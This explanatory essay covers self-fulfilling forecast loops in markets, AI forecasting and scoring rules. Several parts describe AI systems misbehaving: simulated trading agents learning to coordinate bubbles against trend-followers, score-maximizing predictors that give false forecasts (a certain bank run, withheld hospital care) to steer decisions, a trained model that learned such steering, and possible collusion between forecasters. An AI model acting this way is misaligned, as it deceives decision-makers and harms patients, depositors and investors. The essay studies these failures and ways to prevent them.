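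The researchers compared the number who joined with the number who would have joined if everyone had predicted the others correctly. When the copies saw no history and the costs were in no particular order, the typical gap was 6.7 people at the lower loop strength and 14.0 at the higher one. One would expect the gap to grow with loop strength if small errors in predicting the others add up.

When the cost rose steadily, showing the models three past rounds cut the gap from 6.2 to 0.8 at the lower strength and from 11.1 to 5.6 at the higher one. When the cost jumped up and down, the gap remained much larger. In one such sequence at the higher strength, the gap was 13.9 even with the full history, about the same as with no history. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly extending a trend rather than working out what the others would do.

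Not all of their results fit that conclusion. In another sequence without a steady trend, three rounds of history cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3 at the lower strength. Past rounds also show how the other copies respond to different costs, which a good reasoner could use even without a trend. But trend-following clearly helped, and it causes bubbles in a market where the price depends on everyone's forecasts.

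### A race that nobody has yet recorded

None of these studies shows players driving one another to ever deeper levels of reasoning. Nagel's players chose lower numbers over repeated rounds without reasoning more deeply. Gemini-3-Flash got one step ahead of five trend-followers, but there is no sign that they began to model it in return. Zhang and Sarkar's models took extra steps against opponents who could not respond, because their moves were already recorded. Rupprecht and Vural's foragers do adjust their plans to one another's, but only because the simulation makes them calculate that way.

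*The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a race. In its model, people judge how deeply others reason from their own contacts rather than from the whole population. Under its assumptions, this makes them overestimate how common deep reasoning is, which gives them a reason to think through more steps themselves. This prediction about how beliefs form still needs a test in which players can respond to one another.

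A race might also be hard to detect. In the guessing game, guesses could fall because players are reasoning more deeply or because they are copying the last result and going a little lower. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask players in every round what they expect the others to do and what they think the others expect. This is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can question each copy separately without the answers affecting its later play.

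### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing experiments change too many things at once. Replacing GPT-5 Mini with Gemini-3-Flash changes the forecaster's ability, its caution and the information it has about the experiment. The market with six different models included only one combination. A better test would run the same loop with current models and vary ability and the mix of forecasters separately.

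Researchers could vary ability by using one model and changing only how much it may reason before answering. They could vary the mix by filling zero to five of the other places with simple programs that follow trends by a known rule. They could then calculate the best possible forecast for every period and compare the model's forecasts with it. They should also change the figures so that a model can't recall the answer. For example, a dividend of 4 and an interest rate of 8% give a fundamental value of 50 and a loop strength of about 0.93.

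If better prediction steadies the loop, bubbles should become rarer as the model reasons more, regardless of who the other participants are. If good predictors instead go along with the swings, more reasoning should help only when there are few trend-followers, and should make the swings sharper when there are many. The results so far point toward the second pattern, but they come from very few combinations. Repeating the test with negative feedback would show whether the foragers' problem also affects models that can choose how far to revise their forecasts.

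Such an experiment would need many runs to detect small differences between models. If bubbles form half the time, the rate in 50 runs could easily fall anywhere from 36% to 64% by chance. To look for a race, researchers would fill all six places with strong models and ask each one, every period, what it expected the others to forecast. In a race, the number of steps in their answers would keep rising as the models responded to one another.

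## Whether such loops occur in markets and technology

Researchers see every forecast in a laboratory market and know the rule that sets the price, but in a real market they mostly see prices and trades, which rarely show why two traders acted alike. Suppose program A sells shares in a company and program B sells shares in the same company a moment later. B may have reacted to the fall in price that A caused. Both may have responded to the same bad news, with B a little slower. Or B may have predicted that A was about to sell and tried to sell first, but was too slow. The price chart could look the same in all three cases, although B forecasts A's behavior only in the last.

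Comparing past forecasts with outcomes doesn't reveal the loop strength either. For rain, b is zero, because forecasts don't affect the weather. Yet it rains about ten percentage points more often after a good forecaster's 40% forecast than after a 30% forecast, which would suggest that b is 1. The two rise together because the same weather conditions affect both the forecast and whether it rains.

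### Detecting feedback with random noise

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014). In their example, a search engine uses a program to score how newsworthy each result is. The search engine features results with high scores, so more people click on them, and the program treats those clicks as a sign that the results are newsworthy. Today's and tomorrow's scores would be similar even without this loop, so their similarity doesn't show that the loop exists.

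The engineers therefore add a small random number to each score before the search engine uses it. This number is unrelated to anything else, so if the pages that got an extra point today score 0.3 points higher tomorrow on average, the program's own output must have caused the difference. The strength of the feedback is then 0.3. This is close to b, except that it measures the effect on the program's next forecast instead of on the outcome.

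Small amounts of noise disturb the service less but require more data. The standard error of the estimate is roughly the natural spread of tomorrow's scores divided by the spread of the noise and by the square root of the number of pages. If scores naturally vary by 10 points and the noise by 1 point, a standard error of 0.05 requires 40,000 pages. If engineers can predict tomorrow's scores from today's to within about 5 points, 10,000 pages are enough. Wager and colleagues also show how to trace feedback that curves or jumps, provided the feedback is added to the score the program would have given without it.

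This test, which adds random noise to forecasts, is harder to run on a stock market, which produces only one history, than on a search engine, which has many pages to test. It can also miss feedback that comes from mutual prediction. Nobody can anticipate random noise, so the noise shows only how others respond to a forecast after its release. If traders act on what they expect a bank's program to forecast and ignore the published figure, the test will find no feedback.

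Only a program's operator can add the noise, and operators have to look for effects outside their own system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

Sometimes a loop is regular enough to identify without an experiment. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. He followed the prices for several days and found that, once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to about 1.2706 times that new price. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%.

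Eisen guessed that the first seller had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The second probably had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they form a loop with a strength of 1.27, which would raise a price of $100 to $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. The higher price peaked at about that level before one seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other seller's program promptly lowered its own to about $135.

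The two programs reacted to each other's last price without predicting anything. A program that had forecast whether anybody would pay a million dollars for the book would have stopped the loop.

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes, bringing its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points, and then quickly recovered most of the sudden drop. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report that September.

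Investors were already nervous about European government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, at first bought many of these contracts and then sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster, although buyers had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

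The contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. By that time many automated traders in individual shares had stopped to check what was happening, which left so few buyers and sellers that some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The regulators concluded that one large automated sale in a stressed market set off the crash, and that other automated traders' responses deepened it. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites the crash as an example of a spiral in which liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, disappears.

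If each contract that the fund's program sold changed hands five times in all, it would add five contracts to the volume, and the program would sell 9% of five, or 0.45, more. Those sales would add volume in turn, and the program would eventually sell about 1.8 times the original amount. This part of the loop would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than eleven times.

The fund's program made no forecast, and it did much of the damage because it did not take price into account. High-frequency programs do forecast prices a few seconds ahead, and some of the traders who withdrew must have expected further falls. But programs mostly reacted to prices and volume, and nothing in the official account requires traders to have predicted one another's predictions.

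In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This accusation does involve forecasts, because such orders can move a price only if other traders take them as a sign of coming sales. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### Speculators who plan around trend-followers

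Prediction has a larger role in a simulation by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with investors who follow trends, arbitrageurs with a limited ability to correct prices, and a few well-informed speculators. AI programs play the speculators and learn by trial and error. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that such a program keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation, and updates it after every trade. A simple version only reacts to past results, but the version in the simulation also plans by predicting how its trades will change the situation it faces later.

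An invented example shows how speculators can profit by anticipating trend-followers. News raises a share's true value from 100 to 110. Speculators who buy steadily until the price reaches 110 pay 105 on average and gain 5 a share. If they keep buying until the price reaches 115, they pay 107.5 on average, which would normally be a mistake. But trend-followers see the rise and buy too, taking the price to 120. The speculators then sell to them steadily as the price falls back to 110, receiving 115 on average and gaining 7.5 a share.

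The plan is difficult to carry out in a group. Once the price is at 120, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one speculator spoils the plan early, so that no bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish them. In the simulations, the planning programs nevertheless learned to buy together and sell together without communicating, by following rules triggered by the price. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created upward or downward bubbles and profited from the trend-followers as the bubbles unwound.

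The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend-followers instead of correcting them. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives a similar result for programs that learn. Dou, Goldstein and Ji add that programs can discover the strategy, and coordinate on it, without anyone instructing them to.

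Prediction drives this loop, but it goes mostly one way. The speculators anticipate the trend-followers, who just respond to past prices. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, thinks this imbalance could become widespread, because AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. This could make prices harder to interpret.

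Goldstein expects results like these to carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the programs don't know whether they are in an experiment. A bigger concern is that real trend-followers can learn from their losses, and outside traders can bet against a bubble more heavily than the arbitrageurs in a simulation. No one can easily check whether such loops are already happening because, as Goldstein notes, there are no data on which traders use which algorithms.

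### Wealth advisers who sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests the common assumption that the danger comes from AI systems thinking alike and that a greater variety of models would remedy it. It simulates AI advisers that manage savings for many clients, using daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser's views about which shares will do well depend partly on the company that supplies its underlying model. Many advisers also apply automatic safety rules. One cuts a client's shareholdings when prices have been swinging widely, and another halves them once the client has lost more than 15%.

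Kohli measured how far the advisers pushed the market down over five days, and took the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This fall was 0.6% when advisers managed 1% of the market, about 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Kohli then changed one feature of the advisers at a time.

| Change to the advisers | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
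| Much more personalized views | +6% |
| Large random differences in views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on advisers' trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Varied settings for the safety rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, the cap and varied settings together | −63% |

More suppliers made no difference because shared views mostly move money from one company's shares to another's. An adviser who likes one company sells other shares to buy its shares, which can crowd many clients into the same few companies but does not bring down the whole market. The safety rules, by contrast, trigger sales of everything at once, and they all depend on the same price swings. The best remedy was varied settings for rules that respond to price swings and slower trading for rules that respond to losses.

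Variety still protects against the failure of one supplier. When Kohli made one supplier's models too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that supplier served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When every supplier's models made the same mistake, the market fell by about 1.2% however many suppliers there were. So a shared view about the whole market can cause market-wide selling. Kohli's result that views don't matter much depends on the assumption that advisers usually disagree about which shares to hold, and seldom about whether to hold shares.

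Using different suppliers may not add much variety. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compares how language models trade, excluding the part of their behavior that corrects wrong prices. The remaining behavior was more alike in pairs of more capable models, while having the same supplier made no significant difference. Using an estimate from this line of research, Kohli calculates that when one supplier has 80% of the market, the advisers' views vary only as much as those of two independent investors. Splitting the market equally among any number of suppliers would not raise this above the equivalent of 3.5 investors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a related mathematical result, that adding more agents cannot dilute the risk from a model they all share.

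Kohli's simulation shows surprisingly little feedback. In the theory behind it, feedback multiplies a price fall by 1/(1−b), where b depends on how much wealth the advisers manage, how strongly their rules trigger selling and how far their sales move prices. Even in a harsh version, where every adviser used the safety rules and they managed 20% of the market, the estimated b was only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. The estimate counts only responses to the previous day's price change, so it may miss slower reactions. Most of the selling seems to come from many programs responding to the same signal, and none of them predicts the others.

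Synchronized selling can do harm without a strong loop. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, advisers managing 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three effective measures in place. In a replay of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point because they had sold early and begun to buy back. The simulated advisers follow fixed rules, and nobody in the model tries to profit by anticipating their sales. Adding speculators like those in the Wharton study could make the falls larger or smaller.

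Officials have warned of both kinds of danger. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI agents trained in similar ways could "amplify volatility in stress" by all reacting alike (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Kohli models this danger. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Neither report describes a case in which AI agents have already done these things.

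### Whether AI forecasters copy prices

Such loops could occur in prediction markets, where the price is itself a forecast and AI systems increasingly make forecasts too. If AI forecasters copy the price and then trade on their forecasts, their trades could help sustain an accidental move in the price. No one seems to have directly measured how much AI forecasters copy market prices or crowd forecasts.

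There is reason to suspect that such loops occur in markets and technology. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available substitute for true probabilities when it doesn't use actual outcomes. A model that learns to match prices could learn the market's errors along with its useful information. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, discourages copying by scoring them against the market price, so a forecaster that merely copied the price would show no advantage. It also cites an argument that traders use prices as a common reference point for their beliefs, which usually keeps prices accurate but can make them fragile when beliefs and prices reinforce each other.

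The agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* shared errors, but these could come from copying the price or from similar training, so they don't show whether a self-reinforcing loop occurred.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding random noise to the prices an AI forecaster sees. Copies of the forecaster would get the same question and the same news, but slightly different prices. Suppose that forecasts rose by 0.6 points for each extra point in the price shown, and that the forecaster's trades moved the real price by 0.1 points for each point in its forecast. An accidental one-point rise in the real price would then lead to trades that raised it by another 0.06 points. The loop can therefore be weak even when forecasters copy the price heavily, as long as they do little of the trading.

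### Moore's law and forecasts of AI

The chip industry may offer the best real example of predictors coordinating on a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. It became known as Moore's law, and from the 1990s chip companies turned it into joint roadmaps of the technologies the industry would need and when.

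A new generation of chips requires new factories, machines, materials and designs, which come from different companies. A machine maker that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late loses them to a rival. Each company therefore does best by aiming for the date it expects the others to meet, just as drivers do best by keeping to the side of the road they expect others to use. If the companies had all expected transistor counts to double every three years instead of every two, that pace might have sustained itself too.

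Nobody can rerun the history of the semiconductor industry with a different target to find out how much the forecast affected progress. Intel said in 2015 that its pace had slowed to about two and a half years per chip generation, even though everyone knew what the forecast required. A shared forecast can coordinate investment, but it can speed up progress only as far as physics and engineering allow.

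In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasts of AGI also shape what they predict, and compare them with Moore's law, which Moore came to call a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that AGI will arrive early can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI sooner. It can also alarm governments into imposing restrictions, which would delay AGI. The sign of b is therefore uncertain, and its size is even more uncertain. If moving the forecast ten years earlier brought AGI forward by two years, b would be 0.2, and the loop would enlarge any other change in the expected date by a quarter.

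Even a weak loop complicates the evidence about when AGI will arrive. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction, and Sarma and colleagues think that such agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods aren't independent if survey respondents and prediction-market traders read one another's forecasts or the same computing models. Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as evidence, because investors have money at stake. If investors spend more because they have read that AGI is near, a forecaster who cites their spending as further evidence is partly counting the original forecast again.

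## Whether scoring rules can keep AI predictors from fulfilling their own forecasts

An AI system rewarded for accuracy might gain from helping its own forecasts come true, whereas most people who forecast AGI gain nothing extra if their forecasts help to bring it about. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski described this worry in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting program so widely trusted that its answers shape events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the main passages. If the program forecasts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, but a forecast of a fall would also come true. A program rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to choose the better future, and may favor the one that is easier to predict. Demski's narrator calls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face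 forever "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

The real cases in that collection involve people rather than AI. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate election, an unknown pollster published a poll, widely suspected to be fake, that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On a betting market, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running, so it may have made his candidacy a little more likely.

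### Predictors inside predictors

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that one should expect a program, by default, not to recognize itself in its own picture of the world, because it has to learn about itself by observation, as a neuroscientist learns about her own brain. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described how such a program could still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast by thinking about other predictors.

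Suppose that an event has a 40% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p if someone publishes a forecast of p. This is a linear loop with b = 0.5 and a fixed point of 60%. Program A predicts that people will act on a forecast from program B, so it simulates B. The simulated B simulates A in turn, and so on, with less computing power at each level, until the innermost program crashes and gives no forecast. The program simulating the crashed one then forecasts 40%. The next one out calculates the event's probability once people read that forecast, and so forecasts 50%. The following levels give 55%, 57.5% and 58.75%. With enough levels, A's forecast is very close to 60%, although A never accounted for its own influence.

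Maxwell also considered a program that has learned only that B's forecasts always come true. If it starts with a scenario in which B forecasts 40%, the event would then have a probability of 50%, which doesn't fit B's record. The program revises the scenario until B's forecast and the event agree. In the comments, Maxwell acknowledged that this might not always work. The nested simulations, like copying the last outcome, reach the fixed point only when b is between −1 and 1.

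Language models may already be in this position. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model trained to continue text has to infer who or what wrote it, and that AI systems write a growing share of text. When they asked GPT-3.5 for an essay on the future of AI, the essay ended with a credit to "an AI writer", though they note that the model's later training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. Asking for better work makes an AI author more likely. An exceptionally strong game of chess, for example, was almost certainly played by people in 1990 but by a computer in 2022. A model asked for an excellent forecast of next year's share prices may therefore predict what another AI forecaster would write, including how that forecaster would account for other forecasters.

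If a model treats its task as predicting its own output, whatever it writes is correct. This is a linear loop with a = 0 and b = 1, in which every forecast is a fixed point.

### Whether training would produce such a predictor

Developers train most predictors on past data, which no forecast by the new model could have affected, so a model would gain nothing by looking for self-fulfilling forecasts. Replying to Maxwell, Lukas Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on such data, and then left unchanged, probably wouldn't look for them. But if developers keep training a model on events that its forecasts have influenced, the training will favor versions whose forecasts come true.

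Hubinger and colleagues doubt that even training on purely historical data is enough to keep a model from making self-fulfilling forecasts. The data contain no case in which the model gained or lost by allowing for its own influence. A model that reports its honest estimate and one that picks the forecast with the best expected score therefore behave identically on every training example, and differ only once people start acting on the forecasts.

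There is some reason to expect training to produce the honest model rather than the score-maximizing one. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that the honest model is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizing one must also do a calculation that never improves its score in training. Suppose that a forecast of either 80% or 30% would make itself accurate. The honest model might give either, while the score-maximizing model would give 80%, because the event is then easier to predict.

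*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a score-maximizing predictor could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because its developers built it to or because it learned to. Even without such a search, competition could have the same effect if customers keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best record and some forecasters have good records because they push events toward their forecasts. These possibilities don't show how likely a score-maximizing predictor is, but they do mean that developers can't rule one out from the training data alone, so it matters what such a predictor would do.

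### A wrong forecast with a better score

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probability forecasts under which honesty gives the best expected score, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. A common one is squared error. If a forecaster says p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected penalty is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

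The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It falls from 0.25 when the probability is 50% to zero when the event is certain or impossible. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, but a forecaster whose predictions people act on can also reduce the second.

If an event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the announced forecast, the honest forecast is 60%. It matches the event's actual probability and has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100% instead, the actual probability rises to 80%. The 20-point error adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but the event is now more predictable, so the penalty from its remaining uncertainty falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. A forecaster concerned only with its score should therefore announce that the event is certain, although it isn't.

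Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem can arise under any proper scoring rule that strictly favors honesty when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule, there are loops with a single fixed point in which a forecast other than the fixed point scores better. This can happen even when the loop dampens the forecast's influence, as it does when b is below 1.

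The paper's supplement explains why, starting from a case in which an event's probability always becomes whatever was forecast. Under squared error, a forecast of 90% then has an expected penalty of 0.09, and a forecast of 60% has one of 0.24. If the loop is slightly weaker, with b = 0.95, only a forecast of 60% exactly matches the probability it produces. A forecast of 90% produces a probability of 88.5%, but its expected penalty is about 0.10, still far below 0.24. The same argument applies to other proper scoring rules, because they also give better expected scores to correct forecasts toward at least one of the extremes.

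How far the best-scoring forecast is from the fixed point depends on the loop strength. In the next table, the fixed point is always 60% and the forecaster minimizes squared error.

| Loop strength | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
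| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 |

The forecaster exaggerates under positive feedback to push the event toward certainty, while under negative feedback, understating the probability raises the event's actual probability. The error shrinks again when the feedback loop is very strong, because the outcome then closely follows even an exaggerated forecast.

For yes-or-no forecasts graded by squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most the absolute value of the loop strength b times the forecast's distance from 50%. That distance is never more than 50 percentage points, so weak influence does limited harm to accuracy. A loop strength of 0.1, for example, allows an error of at most five points. But the error is zero only in special cases, such as a fixed point of exactly 50% in a weak loop. They also prove that if people's reactions vary randomly and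 smoothly, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

A forecast can also push events from one fixed point toward another. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because publishing any of them would make it accurate. Under their formula for how readers react, a forecast of 100% would make the probability of a run 94.6%. Its expected squared error would be 0.054, the lowest of any forecast, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. An AI that minimized squared error would therefore forecast 100%, even though the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%. A reply in the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* accepts that loops with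 only one fixed point are probably safer.

### Choosing a better rule

For yes-or-no questions, the designers of a scoring rule can make the error as small as they like if they know an upper limit on the loop strength. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the probability. If the loop strength is at most 0.5 and the designers want errors of at most one percentage point, such a rule would lead the forecaster in the first example to announce 62%, and the true probability would be 61%.

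However, the rule punishes the same error about 150 times as heavily for every ten-point rise in the true probability, so it punishes an error at 90% nearly half a billion times as heavily as the same error at 50%. A program trained under this rule might learn almost nothing about events with middling probabilities, and nobody could pay a human forecaster on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves such small errors has stakes that vary exponentially. The rule would also favor some fixed points over others. In the bank example, it would favor the highest, a 90% chance of a run, unless the designers had asked for the probability of survival instead.

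With three or more outcomes, even this solution fails. Every scoring rule leaves some error, and when the forecaster's influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to that influence. The researchers simulated forecasts of five outcomes, graded by squared error, with 1,000 randomly chosen linear reactions to the forecasts. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. Real reactions to forecasts may be weaker or stronger than these random ones.

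Changing how the program learns may work better than changing the scoring rule. Repeated retraining can reach a fixed point if the feedback is weak enough, and it doesn't reward the program for moving the outcomes, because each round treats them as given. But which fixed point the program reaches depends on its first forecast. In the bank example, retraining that starts from a forecast of 50% leads down to 10%, and retraining that starts from 70% leads up to 90%. An arbitrary first forecast can therefore affect whether the bank has a run, even though the program doesn't aim for one.

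Having many predictors can also weaken the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5 times the average forecast, and each predictor minimizes its own expected squared error. A single predictor announces 100%. Two predictors that choose independently each announce 70%, and the true probability is 65%. With ten, each announces about 61.1%, and the probability is about 60.6%. Each of the ten has so little effect on the outcome that exaggerating barely reduces its expected error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which every trader is small.

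This protection depends on the programs choosing independently. Ten copies of one model might each assume that the others will give the same forecast it does. They would then act as one forecaster with their combined influence on the outcome, and all forecast 100%. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this kind of reasoning among AI systems with similar training. The same reasoning lets two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes the forecasts worse.

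### Paying two predictors to beat each other

If forecasts affect events through someone's decision, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct, because a forecast above 70% leads to care and a risk of 20%, while a forecast of 70% or below leads to a risk of 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the care that would save most of them.

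Suppose that the hospital instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower risk. The honest forecasts are 20% with the care and 90% without it. The hospital then gives the care, and the program's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the program forecasts 95% with the care and 90% without it, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected penalty is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast adds no penalty because the hospital never gives the care that would test it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker simply takes the option that looks best, any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single predictor such an incentive. A rule that favored good outcomes could avoid the problem, but the hospital would first have to specify how good every possible outcome is.

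Hudson's solution is to ask two programs the same questions and reward each by the difference between their scores. With squared error, program A receives B's penalty minus its own:

A's expected reward = (B's forecast − q)² − (A's forecast − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, cancels out. Steering the hospital toward a more predictable option would help B exactly as much as A, so A gains nothing from it.

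The hospital also needs a rule for when the forecasts disagree. In the simplest version, it uses the more hopeful forecast for each option, a rule that Hudson's earlier draft, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), calls "optimistic". The proof relies on the fact that each program can guarantee an expected reward of at least zero by being honest. Because the two rewards always add up to zero, both programs expect exactly zero in equilibrium. A situation in which either program could expect more than zero by changing its forecasts is therefore not an equilibrium.

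Suppose both programs say that the risk is 95% with extra care. If A instead forecasts the true risk of 20%, the hospital believes it and gives the care. A's expected reward is then 0.75², or about 0.56, so the shared false forecast can't last. Exaggerating the benefits of an option fails too. If B says that an operation would cut the risk to 5% when the true figure is 50%, the hospital operates, and A can expect to gain about 0.20 by forecasting 50%. In every equilibrium, the hospital takes the best option and both programs forecast its result correctly.

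Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this competitive form can work for every decision-maker. Developers who want honest forecasts of this kind would therefore probably have to build in the competition deliberately.

Forecasts for the rejected options can still be wrong. Both programs could forecast a 95% risk without extra care when the true risk is 90%, and nobody would find out. The hospital can correct this by occasionally choosing at random among the options it finds acceptable. An earlier method, which used a single program, required some chance of taking every option, even a disastrous one. The two-program method also works for long lists, because the decision-maker can repeatedly compare two halves of the list and discard one, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

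### The experiment and its limits

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, usually favoring those that looked best according to the forecasts. The training rewarded the model for influencing that choice, to give it the strongest incentive to do so.

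A model trained alone learned to steer the decision-maker toward actions whose results were easy to predict, so it forecast the chosen action's result more accurately than models trained to beat a copy of themselves. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. The models trained against copies stayed accurate across the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

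In a second test, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model removed the steering faster and more fully than ending the reward for it. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two competitors or trained the model on historical data first. But the competitors were all versions of one model in a tiny world, so the results may not hold for rival companies' models and real decisions.

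The proof assumes that both programs have the correct probabilities. Suppose instead that B has no information and always forecasts 50%, and that the hospital averages the two forecasts, which Hudson shows is also safe when the programs are equally well informed. B's expected penalty is then 0.25 either way. If A is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and A's expected score (B's expected penalty minus its own) is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If A forecasts 95% with the care and 90% without, the averages are 72.5% and 70%, so the hospital withholds the care. A's expected score is then 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so A again gains by steering the decision. Hudson's slightly different versions of one model stayed honest when they disagreed, but their information was much more similar than A's and B's.

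Using two copies of the same model solves this problem but may create another. If each copy assumes that the other will say whatever it says, each expects a reward of zero for any forecast, so the rule no longer favors honesty. Different models could also collude. Their rewards add up to zero, so they can't both gain or both lose points from a shared lie. If both cared about what the hospital did, they could agree to mislead it. Each would be tempted to break the agreement to win points, so the scoring scheme is safest when the models care only about their scores and can't make binding deals.

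The method also requires that forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice the decision-maker asks about. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts could also influence what they order, so Hudson recommends describing the options in detail. This is harder with a bank run. A central bank could ask what would happen if it lent money to a struggling bank, but depositors who read the answer might still panic, and listing every possible response by thousands of depositors would be impractical.

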